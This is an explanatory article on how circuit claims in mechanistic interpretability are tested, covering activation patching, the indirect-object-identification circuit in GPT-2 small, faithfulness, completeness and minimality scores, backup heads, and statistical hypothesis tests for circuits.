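# Evaluating interpretability claims: pass and fail criteria for circuits, and over-attribution to attention

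## What a circuit claim says and how it is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does in terms of its internal computations. Much of the work on language models involves looking for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one particular behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2020 research programme that described networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. Researchers have since reported circuits in language models for choosing between two names, comparing numbers and completing the documentation of Python functions. Many hope this knowledge will help people detect and control dangerous behaviour in AI systems, so it matters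 whether circuit claims are true.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one MLP layer. Every head and every MLP layer adds its output to the vector, and this running vector is the residual stream. For one layer, at one position:

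> x(after) = x(before) + h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₂ + m

Each h is the output of one head and m is the output of the MLP layer. The stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. It does no processing itself, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability that it comes next. Since the final vector is a sum, a researcher can work out roughly how much of a score came directly from each component.

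Attention heads are the only parts that carry information from one position to another. A head first settles how much each earlier position will count for the current one. It does this by matching a query, computed from the vector at the current position i, against a key, computed from the vector at each position j up to and including i:

> Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (Q xᵢ · K xⱼ)

Q and K are matrices that the model learned in training, and the dot stands for a product that is large when query and key match. The softmax turns the matches into shares between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. These shares are the attention weights, and together they form the head's attention pattern. A second pair of learned matrices, V and O, determines what the head takes from each position and in what form it adds this to the stream:

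> hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · O V xⱼ

Where a head attends is therefore separate from what information it moves, as Elhage and colleagues stress. Two heads can attend equally to the word "Mary" while one raises the score of "Mary" and the other lowers it. The example below includes both kinds of head.

An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It cannot fetch anything from elsewhere in the text, but it can transform whatever the heads have already brought in:

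> m = W₂ · GeLU(W₁ x)

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. GeLU is a fixed function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, so the output is not simply a weighted sum of the input. All these formulas omit constant terms, scaling and a normalisation step. MLP layers have been the harder part to explain. Elhage and colleagues mostly studied models without MLP layers, and called this a major weakness of their work.

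### Where the computation happens, and what each part does

If one draws a network as a graph, with components as nodes and their connections as edges, a circuit is a subgraph that contains at least one path from the input to the output. A claim about which components produce a behaviour usually comes with a second claim about how they produce it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call these the "where" and the "what". The "where" names the components. The "what" is an algorithm, together with a mapping that ties the activity of each component to a step in that algorithm. For example, "this head matters for choosing the name" belongs to the "where", while "this head copies names" is a role claim and belongs to the "what". Méloux and colleagues require the mapping to give the same result whether one runs part of the network and then translates its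 state into the algorithm's terms, or translates first and then runs the algorithm.

A researcher can be right about the components and wrong about what they do, and there may not be a single right answer. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on logical functions such as XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), using networks so small that a computer could list every possible subnetwork. Many different subnetworks reproduced the full network's output without error. For a given subnetwork, several incompatible readings of its parts as logic gates also met the consistency condition. Language models are far larger and do messier things, so these results don't show how common the problem is in them. But they do show that reproducing the behaviour isn't enough to establish that a circuit is the only one, let alone what its parts do.

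A claim about "the circuit for X" also depends on what the researcher counts as a part. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide reverse engineering into breaking the network into parts, describing the role of each part, and testing the descriptions. They warn that networks do not naturally divide along the lines of their architecture. One attention head can serve several functions, so *Beyond Components* (2025) treats a head as several independent sub-functions laid on top of each other. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components stayed stable from input to input but overlapped heavily between tasks, while circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but changed from example to example.

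### Logit difference, ablation and activation patching

The standard example in this field comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research. They tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences, for example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject. The task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

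Performance on the task is usually measured by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56, which means the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The indirect object had a higher logit than the subject in 99.3 per cent of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7 per cent for the same model on this task, most likely because it requires the right name to beat every other token, not just the other name.

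The logit difference has two advantages. First, it cancels out effects that are the same for both names. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, imagine a head that raises the logits of all names equally, which matters for the sentence but not for choosing between Mary and John. Second, it is additive, like the residual stream. A component that contributes one point does so regardless of what the others contribute, whereas raising a logit by two points can change a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They also warn that the difference grows equally whether the logit for "Mary" rises or the logit for "John" falls, so an intervention that merely damages a model that was confident of "John" can look like a repair. They suggest checking the two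 logits separately as well.

With a measure in hand, a researcher can intervene on a component and see what changes. Ablation removes the component's contribution, and there are several ways to do it:

- Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Zero is an arbitrary value, though, and later layers may depend on the component's usual average as a sort of constant background. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.
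- Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of sentences. This erases whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant.
- Resample ablation replaces the output with the one that the same component produced on some other sentence. The model then tends to stay closer to the kind of internal state that it normally has.

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, where the choice of sentences to average over matters a great deal. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would have kept the information that some name occurs twice, which is half the solution to the task. To remove that information while preserving the grammar, they averaged over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to".

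Activation patching is more selective, since it tests only for what differs between two chosen prompts. Take the original sentence as the clean prompt. For the corrupted one, change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". The procedure then needs three runs of the model:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the output of every component.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, still counted as "Mary" minus "John".
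3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component with its saved clean output and let all later layers recompute.

Researchers then express the effect as a share of the gap between the first two runs:

> effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means this one component restored the full clean behaviour. Repeating the third run for each of the 144 heads shows which heads matter for this pair of prompts.

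One can also patch in the opposite direction by putting a corrupted output into the clean run, which amounts to resample ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Restoring a component's clean output tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and corrupting the output tests whether it is necessary to keep the behaviour. Suppose that C works only when both A and B supply the right signal. Restoring A alone achieves nothing because B is still corrupted, so restoring one component at a time misses both A and B, while corrupting either one breaks the behaviour and reveals its role. If C needs only one of the two, corrupting A alone does no harm, and A looks unimportant. A late component can also restore the answer by itself simply because its saved output already contains the work of every component before it.

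### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, a variant of patching that lets a patch act only along the direct route from one component to another. They first looked for heads that directly change the logits, then for heads that change those heads, and so on. They ended with 26 attention heads and a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard the name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

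Five positions in the sentence matter. IO is "Mary", S1 is the first "John", S1+1 is the word after it ("went"), S2 is the second "John", and END is the last word ("to"), where the model makes its prediction. The label 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends to | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 | record at "went" that "John" came just before |
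| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | signal that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 | give the same signal by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | lower the score of "Mary" |
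| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | END | varies | take over when the name movers are ablated |

The main route from input to answer looks like this, with each arrow marked by the input of the receiving head that it changes:

```
S1+1   previous-token heads
              |
              | keys
              v
S2     induction heads        duplicate-token heads
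              |                       |
              +-----------+-----------+
                          | values
                          v
END               S-inhibition heads
                          |
                          | queries
                          v
END                  name movers  <--- values --- IO ("Mary")
                          |
                          v
                   logit of "Mary"
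```

At the second "John" (S2), the duplicate-token and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before, and at what position. The S-inhibition heads, which put an average of 0.51 of their attention on S2, carry that information to the end of the sentence. Their output there enters the queries of the name movers, which therefore attend mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy what they attend to.

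One patching experiment tests the middle of this chain. Wang and colleagues ran the model on the same sentences with the first two names swapped, so "John" was still the repeated name but first appeared in the other position. They then inserted the S-inhibition heads' outputs from these sentences into the original run. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, and the model now ranked the wrong name first. The heads evidently pass on the position of the repeated name, and this matters more than the name itself, since the difference fell only to 1.77 when the researchers inverted just the information about the name.

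The number of these heads found in a search depends on how the prompts are changed. Zhang and Nanda repeated the search with ordinary patching. When they changed only the second "John" and measured the logit difference, they detected one of the three name movers. They found all three with nearly every version of the method when they replaced the first two names with random ones. Which heads to include in the circuit is also partly a matter of choice. Wang and colleagues kept eight backup heads because each had an effect above 2 per cent, a cut-off they call arbitrary. The abstract in the conference listing of their paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, gives 28 heads, but the table in the paper lists 26.

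All the listed components are attention heads. Wang and colleagues focused on heads because only heads move information between positions. They left the MLP layers running in the circuit and list the effect of those layers among the things they do not understand.

According to the three-step story, the name movers write the answer. To check that they had missed no copies, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, and were surprised that the logit difference dropped by only 5 per cent. They searched again, found other heads that had taken over the name movers' role, and added eight of them to the circuit as a new class, the backup name movers. This may well be the correct description of GPT-2 small. But a more sceptical reader could have counted the same result as a failed prediction, and Wang and colleagues do not say what size of drop would have made them give up the claim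 that the name movers write the answer.

Barez and colleagues report growing calls for interpretability claims that are falsifiable and reproducible. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), AI agents propose roles for the components of an already located circuit, and their instructions also tell them to prefer precise, falsifiable hypotheses and to assume no role in advance. For the account of the 26 heads in GPT-2 small to be falsifiable, it must be possible to say what result would have shown it to be wrong.

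## Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Besides their patching experiments, Wang and colleagues proposed three numerical criteria for judging circuits. A circuit should do the task about as well as the whole model (faithfulness), contain everything the model uses for the task (completeness), and contain nothing irrelevant (minimality). Faithfulness has since become the usual score for choosing between circuits, both for researchers and in their automated search programs.

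### The three criteria

All three criteria use the same quantity. Let M be the full model and C a circuit. To run the circuit by itself, one runs the whole model but ablates every component outside C. F(C) is the average performance that remains over a set of prompts, which for the IOI task means the average logit difference (3.56 for the full model). Faithfulness compares F(C) with F(M):

> faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

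Most later work uses a normalised score, which takes account of how well the model does when nothing of the circuit is left. In the version that Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use, ∅ stands for the fully ablated model:

> normalised score = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 2.9. The score is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80 per cent of the logit difference lost to full ablation. The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A circuit with a logit difference of 0.2 would score −0.1, and one with 3.8 would score 1.1. A score above 1 can happen when the ablation removes components that work against the right answer, as the negative name movers do.

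Such values are tolerable when they fall just outside the range. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, got values much further out when they looked for circuits behind a model's answers to individual multiple-choice questions. They measured performance as the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones, and used the model's performance on a corrupted version of the question as the baseline.

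| Question | Full model | Baseline | Circuit | Normalised score | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

In the first row the model and the baseline are only 0.12 apart, so dividing by that gap inflates everything. The second row is odder. The model did better on the corrupted question than on the real one, the circuit did worse than both, and the score still came out above 1. Averaging doesn't help: the mean of 2.15 and −1.57 is 0.29, which describes neither circuit. Wu and Barez therefore suggest a bounded score, which penalises a circuit equally for exceeding the model and for falling short of it:

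> bounded score = 1 − min(|F(M) − F(C)| / |F(M) − F(∅)|, 1)

Completeness requires circuit and model to stay alike when one damages both in the same way. For every subset K of the circuit, this quantity should be small:

> incompleteness score = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Wang and colleagues motivate this with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough for the task. A researcher who finds only the first has a perfectly faithful circuit. If K is the whole first circuit, removing it leaves nothing of C, while M can still do the task using the second.

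Minimality concerns each single part v of the circuit. There should be at least one subset K, not containing v, for which this quantity is large:

> minimality score = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

The subset K is needed because parts of a circuit can be redundant. If the researcher's circuit includes both halves of the imaginary model, removing a part of the first half changes nothing while the second half is intact, but destroys the behaviour once the second half has been removed.

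Minimality requires only one suitable subset K for each part, so finding that K is enough to show that the part matters. Completeness has to hold for every subset, and a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million of them. Nobody can confirm completeness for a circuit of realistic size, so researchers can only search for a subset that refutes it.

### How the IOI circuit scored

The 26-head circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, which is 13 per cent of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, so researchers usually say that the circuit recovers 87 per cent of the model's performance. It also passed the minimality test, though some heads passed only narrowly. For each head, Wang and colleagues found a subset K for which removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value, or about 0.04.

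Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's completeness in three ways. First they removed random subsets of the circuit, then whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. The circuit's behaviour stayed close to the model's in both tests. Finally they built subsets one component at a time, each time adding the component that drove the two furthest apart. This search found subsets with an incompleteness score of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original logit difference. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes. The researchers had no explanation for them, and they acknowledge that the circuit fails the hardest tests.

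They also scored a simpler circuit with 13 heads instead of 26, which left out the backup and negative name movers and several other heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit, so anyone choosing by faithfulness alone would have picked the simpler one. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but under the step-by-step search both circuits did about equally badly.

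The 87 per cent figure shows that, on the sentences tested and with mean ablation of all other heads, these 26 heads and the MLP layers preserve most of the preference for the right name. This is a meaningful result, since most sets of 26 heads presumably would not do so. But it does not show that the model has no other way of finding the name, or that each head does what its label suggests.

### Backup components

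When a model has a backup for a component, ablating that component is a poor test of whether it matters. Niels and Iván give a small example in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*. Component A does the first half of a task, and either B₁ or B₂ can do the second half. Normally B₁ suppresses B₂, but ablating B₁ lets B₂ take over.

| Components left running | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B₁, B₂ (full model) | 1 |
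| A, B₁ | 1 |
| A, B₂ | 1 |
| A | 0.5 |

Ablating B₁ alone doesn't reduce the model's performance, although B₁ contributes half of it in the intact model. The circuit made of A and B₁ is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because removing B₁ drops the circuit to 0.5 while the model stays at 1. To pass the completeness test, a circuit must include every backup, and Niels and Iván think that requirement is debatable. Whether the circuit needs B₂ seems to depend on the question. It can omit B₂ if it is meant to show what normally produces the answer, but not if it is meant to show what would have to be removed to stop the behaviour.

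The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are one known case of this pattern. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one layer of a language model can cause later layers to compensate, a form of self-repair they called the Hydra effect. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, measured how much it distorts the ranking of heads in the IOI circuit. Patching in outputs from another prompt had an effect of 0.74 for the backup name movers and only 0.14 for the ordinary ones. Taken at face value, these effects would mean that the backups are the main mechanism.

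Their remedy comes from philosophical work on causation. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it anyway, so by the simple test her throw made no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, her throw does make a difference. In a language model, this means patching one set of components while pinning some later ones at their values from the original run, so that the patch can't change them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pinned components witnesses. Averaging over many choices of witnesses raised the effect of the name movers to 1.16 and lowered that of the backups to 0.60, which is still large for heads that supposedly become active only when other heads fail. The backups may also contribute in the intact model, or the values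 patched in from the other prompt may themselves disrupt the model.

Nobody can test every combination of components and witnesses in a large model. JuntaLearner, the search method that Vaidyanathan and colleagues built on this idea, learns which combinations are worth testing:

1. Give every head an adjustable number that governs how likely the method is to select it.
2. Draw several sets of heads, patch each set, pin a random selection of later heads, and measure the loss in performance.
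3. Adjust the numbers so that sets with large effects become more likely.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets, then rank the heads by how strongly the training pushed for each one.

The large sets come first because some effects appear only when a head and its backup fail together. To judge the results, Vaidyanathan and colleagues added two measures to faithfulness. The first, which they call kill, concerns what happens when one patches the circuit and leaves everything else running:

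> kill = (F(M) − F(M without C)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

A circuit that performs its task faithfully gets a low kill score if a backup elsewhere is active. A high score may only mean that the circuit contains components that every task depends on, so the second measure, net, subtracts the average damage to other tasks from the kill score. If patching a circuit gives a kill score of 0.9 on its own task and 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 on four others, the average damage to the others is 0.1 and the net score is 0.8.

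On five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner beat the faster approximate methods on kill and net, and did at least as well as patching heads one by one. Its developers designed both measures, and kill is close to what the method optimises. But it also beat one competing method's published circuits on a faithfulness measure from an independent benchmark. The witnesses add more in some models than in others, since patching a head and its backup in the same set already exposes much of the redundancy.

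### How the rules of scoring change the verdict

A faithfulness score depends on several decisions that have nothing to do with the circuit, including the type of ablation. As Niels and Iván point out, a circuit that leaves out a part with a constant non-zero output may score badly under zero ablation and very well under resample ablation, which puts the same value back. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in 2024 that switching the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of the methods that search for circuits. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite this result as the reason their software library, CircuitKIT, reports six diagnostics for every circuit instead of one score. They add that research code usually fixes one type of ablation, so numbers from different papers are often not comparable.

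A circuit's score also depends on how performance is measured. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, rescored the IOI circuit by counting how often it gave the same answer as the full model, and got 99 per cent instead of the 87 per cent based on logit difference. They also changed the ablation and defined the circuit by its connections, so the two figures differ in more than the measure. Still, a circuit can lose an eighth of the logit difference and almost always give the same name as the full model. The published circuit for completing Python documentation matched its model's answer in only 34 per cent of cases.

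Evaluators also choose whether to score whole components or single connections. Suppose a search method keeps the connection from head 3.0 to head 7.9 and discards the one from 3.0 to 9.6. Scoring by connection tests the circuit with only the connections the search kept. Scoring by component is more lenient because it lets 3.0, as part of the circuit, send its normal output everywhere, including to 9.6. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* and found that scoring by component raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They write that most circuit studies use this approach.

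Whether a circuit meets these criteria can also depend on how one divides the model into components. In another example by Niels and Iván, component A solves the task alone, and two further components always output +1 and −1, which cancel. The circuit with all three passes the minimality test because removing either constant changes the sum, even though A alone is just as faithful. If one treats the two constants as a single component, the larger circuit fails the test because that component can be removed without harm. The word "incomplete" also doesn't fit in this example, because the circuit made of A and +1 fails the completeness test and one fixes it by removing +1.

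Finally, F is an average over prompts, and Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness as the difference between the circuit's average and the model's. If a circuit overshoots the model by 2 points on half of the prompts and undershoots by 2 on the rest, its faithfulness gap is zero. This matters because circuits' behavior varies between prompts. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for the inputs on which published circuits differ most from their models. According to Makou and colleagues, the two found that the IOI circuit can fail systematically on ordinary inputs.

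### Higher scores for worse circuits

Geng and colleagues tested whether faithfulness is still a safe way to compare circuits when the same rules apply to all of them. They took the published circuits for four tasks, along with ten small models built to contain a known mechanism, and made altered versions of each circuit. Each version replaced between one part and 75 per cent of the original parts with the same number from outside the circuit.

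Every version then got two scores. For faithfulness, Geng and colleagues measured how close the circuit's output probabilities came to the model's on 100 prompts. For behaviour, they used 100 other prompts and counted how often the circuit gave the model's answer (or, in the year-comparison task, a correct one). They always measured behaviour with resample ablation and varied the ablation only for the faithfulness score. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with the worse behaviour has the higher faithfulness. These are the percentages of misranked pairs among the altered versions:

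| Task | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two names (IOI) | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Comparing years | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Python documentation | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronyms | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

In the year-comparison task, a researcher who chose between circuits by their zero-ablation scores would have picked the worse one more than half the time. In the misranked pairs, the chosen circuit was an average of 25.5 percentage points worse on the behavioural measure. The last two columns deserve somewhat less weight, because the behavioural measure also uses resample ablation, which favours scores based on the same ablation.

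The results in the first column are harder to dismiss, although the errors there are mostly small. The median loss across the four tasks was one percentage point. With 100 prompts and three resampled runs for each, that is about three answers in 300 for a task with one answer per prompt. But the loss was five points or more for 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs. Misranking was also more common when Geng and colleagues compared circuits that four automated search methods had produced for the same tasks. With resample ablation, between 13.2 and 24.4 per cent of pairs were misranked, depending on the method. Switching to another faithfulness measure, such as logit difference, did not solve the problem.

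Geng and colleagues suspect that the ablation itself distorts the scores. A circuit's components normally receive signals from components outside it. Ablation replaces those signals, so the circuit runs under conditions that never occur in the intact model, and it may score well because it copes with these conditions. To test this, they picked 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original outside signals without changing either circuit. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that corrected the order, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of outside connections was enough.

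Geng and colleagues allowed themselves up to 50 random attempts per pair, so the test was not very hard to pass. They concede that the restored signals may also have carried part of the answer. I still think the result is decent evidence that the altered surroundings contribute to the misranking, but it is no evidence that the better-behaved circuit is the true mechanism.

### Different circuits, same function

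If two searches return different circuits that both score well, the model does not necessarily have two mechanisms. Makou and colleagues used a simple copying task to test whether different circuits imply different mechanisms. The model receives five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and it has to continue with the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a mixed condition. They ran an automated search three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

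The circuits were less specialised than they looked. In the largest model, two circuits for different bands shared only 37 per cent of their combined connections on average, and those for rarer words were larger. But two circuits for the same band shared only 39 per cent, so most of the difference came from variation between runs of the search. Stronger evidence came when Makou and colleagues added the connections that appeared for only one band to a shared core. These connections helped on the other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own. In the four larger models, the connections common to most of the bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

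A null result like this could mean that the tests are too weak to detect a difference. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task that requires two different rules and confirmed by ablation that the models used separate components for each. The same analysis did find two mechanisms in these models. They did not look at single token positions or at features inside a component, so some specialisation could still exist at those levels.

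The reverse mistake is also possible, because one circuit with a high score may combine two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues found separate circuits in Llama-3.1-8B for addition and for entity binding (remembering which object is in which box). Each circuit failed on the other's task. The addition circuit got a normalised score of −0.17 on entity binding, worse than the fully ablated baseline. They then searched for a single circuit using an equal mix of prompts from both tasks.

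| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit's connections show that it combines two tasks, which is not apparent from the last row. Of these connections, 15 per cent came from the addition circuit alone, 55 per cent from the entity-binding circuit alone and 28 per cent from both, while only 2 per cent were new.

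The researchers in that experiment had made the mixture themselves, but a dataset for what people call a single task might also contain one that nobody has noticed. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter but not the task itself. For example, one variant of the IOI sentences had three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others, for 136 pairs of variants across three models. A circuit passed if it did as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit, within sampling noise.

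Both circuits passed in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs one passed and the other failed, and in 7 both failed. Some of the one-way failures may be slight, since any shortfall beyond noise counted as a failure, and one mechanism may simply include the other. Others were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for prompts about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

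These results do not necessarily contradict those of Makou and colleagues, because the tasks differ. Rai and colleagues also included a copying task, on which all nine pairs passed in both directions. Both studies found that overlap between circuits is a poor guide to whether they do the same thing. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that passed in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that passed in one, and 0.45 for the seven pairs that failed in both. To find out whether a circuit explains a new kind of prompt, one has to run it on that kind of prompt. Until someone does, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list has been shown to explain only those questions.

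## Stating pass and fail conditions before the experiment

Wang and colleagues' circuit recovers 87 per cent of the model's logit difference, but no pass mark goes with that figure. A score becomes a test when a researcher settles five things before seeing it:

- a prediction, such as "ablating the three name movers will lower the logit difference"
- a threshold, such as "by at least half"
- a comparison group, such as other sets of three heads from the same layers
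- a result that counts as failure, such as a smaller drop, or an equal drop for the other sets
- a condition that makes the experiment void, such as a model that can't do the task on the chosen sentences.

Under these rules, the 5 per cent drop that Wang and colleagues measured would have counted as a failure, and the backup name movers would have been a new hypothesis that needed new evidence.

### Three strict tests

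Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria for circuits into statistical tests. In such a test, the researcher assumes that a null hypothesis is true, computes a test statistic from the data, and rejects the hypothesis if a value that extreme would be very unlikely under it. Shi and colleagues set the limit at 5 per cent. They define circuits by their connections, or edges, and write s for performance on a single prompt.

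The equivalence test compares the circuit C with the full model M, prompt by prompt. If the two are equally good, each should win about half the time:

> H₀: |P(s(C) > s(M)) − 1/2| < 0.1

The test statistic is how far the circuit's observed share of wins is from one half. The circuit counts as equivalent to the model if its true share is between 40 and 60 per cent. The test doesn't account for the size of each win, so a circuit can pass despite large errors in both directions, but fails if it always falls just short of the model.

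The independence test concerns what remains after one removes the circuit. If the circuit did all the work, the remainder's performance should vary from prompt to prompt in a way that has nothing to do with the full model's:

> H₀: s(M without C) is independent of s(M)

The statistic here is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of dependence that also detects non-linear relationships. Shi and colleagues shuffled the model's scores among the prompts many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that showed more dependence than the real data, and the circuit fails if it is below 0.05.

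For minimality, one needs to know how much a score changes when a useless edge disappears. Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, assumed that it was useless, and removed one of its edges. They did this 10,000 times for the two circuits in GPT-2 small and 1,000 times for the others. With δ for the average change in performance, the null hypothesis for an edge e of the circuit is:

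> H₀: P(δ(e) > δ(added edge)) > 0.9

The statistic is the share of added edges whose removal mattered less than e's. The circuit is not minimal if the test rejects the null hypothesis for even one edge after correcting for the number of edges tested.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two are synthetic and serve as a check on the tests themselves. For each of these, a compiler called Tracr translated a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit was known.

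| Circuit | Equivalence (share of wins) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter's share (synthetic) | pass by construction | pass (1.00) | pass |
| Reversing a sequence (synthetic) | pass by construction | pass (1.00) | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence (induction) | fail (3%) | pass (0.67) | pass |
| Choosing between two names (IOI) | fail (24%) | fail (0.01) | fail |
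| Comparing years | fail (7%) | fail (0.00) | fail |
| Python documentation | fail (10%) | fail (0.01) | reported both ways |

The equivalence test can't be run on the synthetic circuits because they give exactly the same output as their models, so neither ever outperforms the other. The main results list the Python circuit as passing on minimality, but the appendix lists only the induction and synthetic circuits as minimal and reports that fewer than half of the Python circuit's edges could be distinguished from useless ones.

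In all three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit meets the criterion, so it passes unless the data provide enough evidence against it. A small or noisy dataset therefore makes passing easier. The induction data came from 40 text sequences, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real defect.

The failures on minimality are more informative. About half of the edges in the year-comparison circuit, and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, could each be removed without much loss of faithfulness. But because the test removes one edge at a time from an otherwise intact circuit, it can't distinguish a useless edge from one that has a backup, as Wang and colleagues' version can.

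### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

Hardly any circuit from a trained model passes the strict tests, so Shi and colleagues added two that compare the circuit with random ones. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it had the desired number of edges. Let d be the distance between a circuit's performance and the model's, so that lower is better. The null hypothesis of the sufficiency test is:

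> H₀: P(d(C) < d(random circuit)) ≤ 0.9

This time the null hypothesis is that the circuit beats a random circuit with a probability of at most 0.9, and the circuit passes only if we reject that hypothesis. We count how many of 100 random circuits it beats. If the true probability were 0.9, it would beat 95 or more of them 5.8 per cent of the time and 96 or more 2.4 per cent of the time. It therefore needs to beat at least 96 to pass at the 5 per cent significance level.

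The IOI and year-comparison circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's edges. The other two circuits beat random circuits with 30 per cent of the edges. The 90 per cent result is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit of that size will usually still lack some edges that matter. Researchers can make the test harder by enlarging the random circuits, but larger ones are more likely to contain the whole candidate circuit. If a tenth of them do, researchers can't expect the candidate to beat more than the other nine tenths.

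The partial necessity test compares the damage from removing each circuit:

> H₀: P(removing C does more damage than removing a random circuit) ≤ 0.9

The statistic is again the share of random circuits that the candidate beats, where beating a circuit now means doing more damage than it does. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits were drawn from the edges outside C, but the Python circuit failed when the random circuits were drawn from the whole model.

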